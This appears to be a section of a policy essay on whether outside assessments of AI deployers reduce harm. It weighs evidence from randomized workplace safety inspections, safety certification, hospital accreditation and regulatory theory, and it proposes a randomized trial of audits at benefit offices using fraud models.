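Some of the best evidence that an assessor's visit can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. In California, inspectors chose some firms in high-injury industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones from the same industries and regions, using records from 1996 to 2006. Relative to the comparison firms, the inspected firms' injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of their injury claims by 26%. The fall in costs makes it less likely that workers had just stopped reporting minor injuries. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

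Although the inspections were random, the researchers had no list of the firms that were entered in the lottery but not selected. They had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that were selected but never inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an official Department of Labor review of the study, therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate. The evidence is still fairly persuasive, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

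The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme, this time with the full lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over about four years than those not selected. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction there was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong.

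Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect for the programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the gap is probably because the lower estimate did not account for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, as 24% were within three years. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,300 per injury prevented, excluding what employers spent on repairs. The researchers also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where they predicted inspections would prevent the most.

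If an assessment had the same proportional effect at the invented office, a 4% fall would spare about 31 people a year from a wrongful stop, and a 9.5% fall would spare 73. A full audit taking 40 working days would then use between half a day and one and a third days of an assessor's time for each person spared in the first year, which seems well worth it.

AI assessments may have less effect than workplace safety inspections. Safety inspectors can fine an employer, and injuries tend to raise its insurance costs. A hired AI assessor can't punish anyone, and a wrongful stop saves the office money. The inspection results therefore apply best to a regulator that visits deployers and can order repairs, and are weaker evidence for an audit that an organisation commissions and can ignore.

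### Certificates and selection bias

A certificate for managing AI more closely resembles one for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, payrolls and average earnings grew faster than those of non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is about the quality of goods and services, so a large drop in injuries would have been surprising.

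The main difficulty with such studies is selection bias. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to want one. In a hypothetical example, 20% of the payments stopped by each of 50 well-run benefit offices were stopped wrongly, compared with 50% at each of 50 badly run offices. Forty of the well-run offices and ten of the badly run ones get certified, but certification has no effect on these rates. The certified offices average 26% and the others 44%, so a careless analyst would credit the certificate with an 18-point improvement.

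The bias can also run the other way if offices call in an assessor only after a scandal, because assessed offices will then look worse than the rest. Their results may improve the following year only because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another, but the assessor may get the credit.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate the effect of safety certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared how each group changed over time, and estimated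 that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

Matching can account only for recorded differences. If a new manager both improved safety and applied for the certificate, the manager's work could look like an effect of the certificate. Still, the result is encouraging, and the contrast with ISO 9001 makes sense, since OHSAS 18001 concerns injuries directly. An AI certificate is more likely to protect claimants if its requirements concern wrongful decisions and not just general good management. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose its controls, so its effect could vary widely between certified organisations.

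### Hospital accreditation

Hospitals are a useful comparison for AI because their safety also depends on skilled staff exercising judgement. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined 4.2 million admissions at 4,400 hospitals. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

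| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that hospital accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. They set a strict threshold because they were making several comparisons, and the gap in medical deaths missed it. But a gap of 0.4 percentage points would be one death in every 250 patients, which matters if it is real. However, richer hospitals are probably more likely to seek accreditation, and that alone could produce the gap.

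The study also can't show whether assessment is better than no assessment, because state agencies inspected the hospitals in the comparison group. A hospital under state review can expect an unannounced visit every year, while accreditors must visit at least every three years. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that the two kinds of review may have become similar in method and effectiveness. For AI, the study mainly gives reason not to assume that a paid accreditor does more good than a public inspector.

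The effect of accreditation on healthcare probably depends on the scheme. Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis and classed 135 (79%) as favourable to accreditation or certification and only four as negative. This count gives better record-keeping the same weight as fewer deaths, and favourable results may be easier to publish. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect and five reported none. But *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital rose after accreditation for reasons its researchers couldn't establish.

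Being watched may improve safety as much as an assessment's requirements do. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted to 1,984 US hospitals during a surprise inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it, using records from 2008 to 2012. Patients admitted during the inspection were slightly less likely to die within 30 days. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement didn't seem related to anything the inspectors checked. The researchers thought greater vigilance might explain it. Death rates returned to their previous level after the inspections, as Lam and colleagues note.

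If the benefit office's caseworkers respond the same way, a week-long visit will produce about a week of careful reviews. Planted errors that could appear on any day of the year would probably do more good, because caseworkers couldn't tell when to relax.

### When it makes sense to regulate management

A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a guard on a saw. It can also limit results, such as the amount of smoke from a chimney, or require an organisation to plan how it will control its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare these three approaches in *Management-Based Regulation*. Using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they argue that requiring such plans can work well when the organisations differ greatly from one another and their results are hard to monitor.

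Many AI deployers fit that description. A benefit office, a hospital and a haulage company need different safeguards, and if a benefit is wrongly stopped and nobody appeals, the error doesn't appear in the figures. The argument is weaker where results are easy to observe. For example, a buyer can check whether a transcription tool gets drug names right by comparing its notes with the recordings, and can set a maximum error rate without examining the supplier's internal processes.

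Coglianese and Lazer also point out that "good management" is ambiguous, and that regulators have to intervene at several stages for this approach to work. Regulators need the resources to judge whether a plan is adequate and later check whether the organisation followed it, because collecting plans alone will mostly show them how well organisations write.

### Paper compliance and false reassurance

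The accounting scholar Michael Power warned about such paperwork in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that audits can become "rituals of verification", in which organisations rearrange their work to produce evidence for auditors, and producing it gradually replaces the purpose of the work. If new forms took up a quarter of the benefit office caseworkers' review time, the caseworkers would have 9 minutes per flag instead of 12, and the assessment would have made wrongful stops more likely.

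Power's objection is a serious one for assessments that consist mainly of reading documents. It applies less to seeded tests and rechecked cases, which are hard to pass with paperwork alone. An assessor can also record the staff hours each requirement takes and propose dropping requirements that have never changed a decision. Power's argument doesn't show that organisations would behave better with no outside checks, and the workplace inspections suggest that at least some checks help.

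A favourable audit can also reassure people about matters it never covered. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties group's method to claim it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", while facing legal action over how it had obtained its photographs. Bias audits under New York City's hiring law could similarly reassure applicants, since the audits don't examine how recruiters use the scores.

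Stating an assessment's limits on its first page helps, but marketing departments will quote the grade without them. The contract should therefore let the assessor publish a correction if the organisation misrepresents the result. Refusing to assess anything wouldn't prevent false reassurance, because a supplier's brochure can reassure a director just as much as an audit report.

### Costs, delay and systems that should not exist

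When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and an organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. These forecasts are for an early draft of the law and cover legal compliance, not a full assessment of a deployer.

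A quality management system could cost too much for a five-person supplier, though large companies can spread the cost over many products. Regulators can reduce the burden with templates, shared assessors and shorter checks for low-risk uses. But checking whether a system wrongly cuts off people's income is part of the cost of using it, so an organisation that can't pay for the check can't afford the system.

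A related worry is that assessment delays useful systems. Suppose a hospital has bought an alert that would prevent two deaths a month. If the alert works, holding it back for a three-month assessment would mean six deaths that it could have prevented. But launching the benefit office's fraud model without checks would lead to about 15 wrongful stops a week under hurried review. Whoever sets the timetable should therefore estimate the harm from both delay and haste. The organisation can often launch on one ward or in one team during the assessment, provided that it can reverse any harm quickly.

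Some critics object that assessing a system lends it legitimacy. An assessor who helps the benefit office review its flags more carefully has accepted that the office should score its claimants for fraud. Claimants might disagree, and perhaps nobody has asked them. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits tend to neglect the people a system affects. They give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally put the police, as users, ahead of the communities the police patrol.

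The objection is right that no test of caseworkers can settle whether the scoring is acceptable. An assessor can include "don't use it" among the options, report what claimants' representatives think and, if the assessment takes the system's purpose as given, say so. But whether to accept the scoring is for elected politicians and the courts to decide. The EU has already banned some uses of AI, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and no audit result can make those uses lawful.

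### Other ways to spend the money

An organisation with a fixed safety budget could spend it on technical tests, regular counts of wrongful decisions, or compensation for the people it harms. The costs in the table are based on half an hour for each rechecked case and a 7.5-hour working day.

| Approach | Rough cost at the invented office | When it may be the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | 13 days to recheck 200 flags | Many organisations use the same product in the same way |
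| Outcome monitoring | 7 days to recheck 100 stopped payments | The harm is common, and a careful person can recognise it from the file |
| Liability | Little until somebody claims | Victims know who harmed them and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile |
| Organisational assessment | 5–10 days for a review, 30–60 for a full audit | The cause is unknown, or the harm is too severe to wait for |

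For a widely used product, testing gives the most benefit for the effort, because one good test can serve a thousand customers. For the fraud model, the office should probably begin with outcome monitoring. Four rechecks a year would take about 27 days and reveal a wrongful share of 56% within the first three months. A full audit makes more sense after that, when the office knows it has a problem but doesn't know why.

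Monitoring outcomes works badly for rare disasters such as the Tempe crash. Legal liability works better for such accidents than for benefit decisions. A crash victim's family can identify the company and may win a large sum, which gives the company a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution before anyone is hurt. A claimant who wrongly loses a few weeks' benefit may not know that software was involved, and a lawyer would cost more than she could recover.

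These approaches also depend on each other. A court needs records to decide who was at fault, and an assessor's report may supply them. An insurer could ask for an assessment before covering an organisation, as some insurers already do for fire safety.

### A study that would settle more

A national government could learn much more by randomly assigning assessments among similar public agencies. Suppose 120 benefit offices use comparable fraud models, and the government has enough assessors for only 60 this year. It could choose the 60 by lottery and assess the others two years later. Since some offices have to wait anyway, a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing.

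The main outcome should be the share of wrongful stops in a random sample of 100 stopped payments per office, rechecked by people who don't know which offices had an assessment. They should also recheck some cleared flags, in case offices reduce wrongful stops by letting fraud through. Offices already record appeals and the share of decisions that tribunals reverse, but both measures can be misleading. If an assessor persuades an office to explain appeal rights more clearly, for example, appeals may rise while wrongful stops fall.

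For a standard 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of offices needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × s² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of offices' wrongful shares, *r* is the correlation between an office's results before and after the assessments, and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting. If the average share is 40%, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points and the correlation is 0.8, detecting a fall of 4 points takes 60 offices in each group. Without measurements from before the lottery, it would take about 166 in each group. The standard deviation and correlation are guesses, which a small pilot could replace with estimates.

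Rechecking 100 payments at each of 120 offices, before and after, would take about 1,600 working days. Sixty full audits at 40 days each would take another 2,400. That is expensive for a research project, but the government would be paying for most of the audits anyway. It could also add a third group of 60 offices that received only their own recheck results. If those offices improved as much as the assessed ones, the government could save most of the cost of auditing.

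The workplace studies suggest some precautions. The government should keep the full list of offices in the lottery, which Levine and colleagues lacked in California. Researchers should publish their analysis plan beforehand and compare the offices by the group they were drawn into, even if some assessments never happen. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, factories in both groups had audits and only the auditors' incentives differed, so it did not test the effect of auditing itself.

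The study would raise an ethical problem because the researchers would find wrongly stopped payments at offices still waiting for an assessment. They would have to get those payments restored at once, and agree in advance on an error rate at which an office would leave the queue and get help immediately. These steps would make the measured effect somewhat smaller, but keeping the comparison group intact would not justify letting a claimant lose her home.

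Even a well-run trial of this kind would reveal little about rare accidents, because 120 offices might not have one in two years. It also couldn't be repeated among the leading AI developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.
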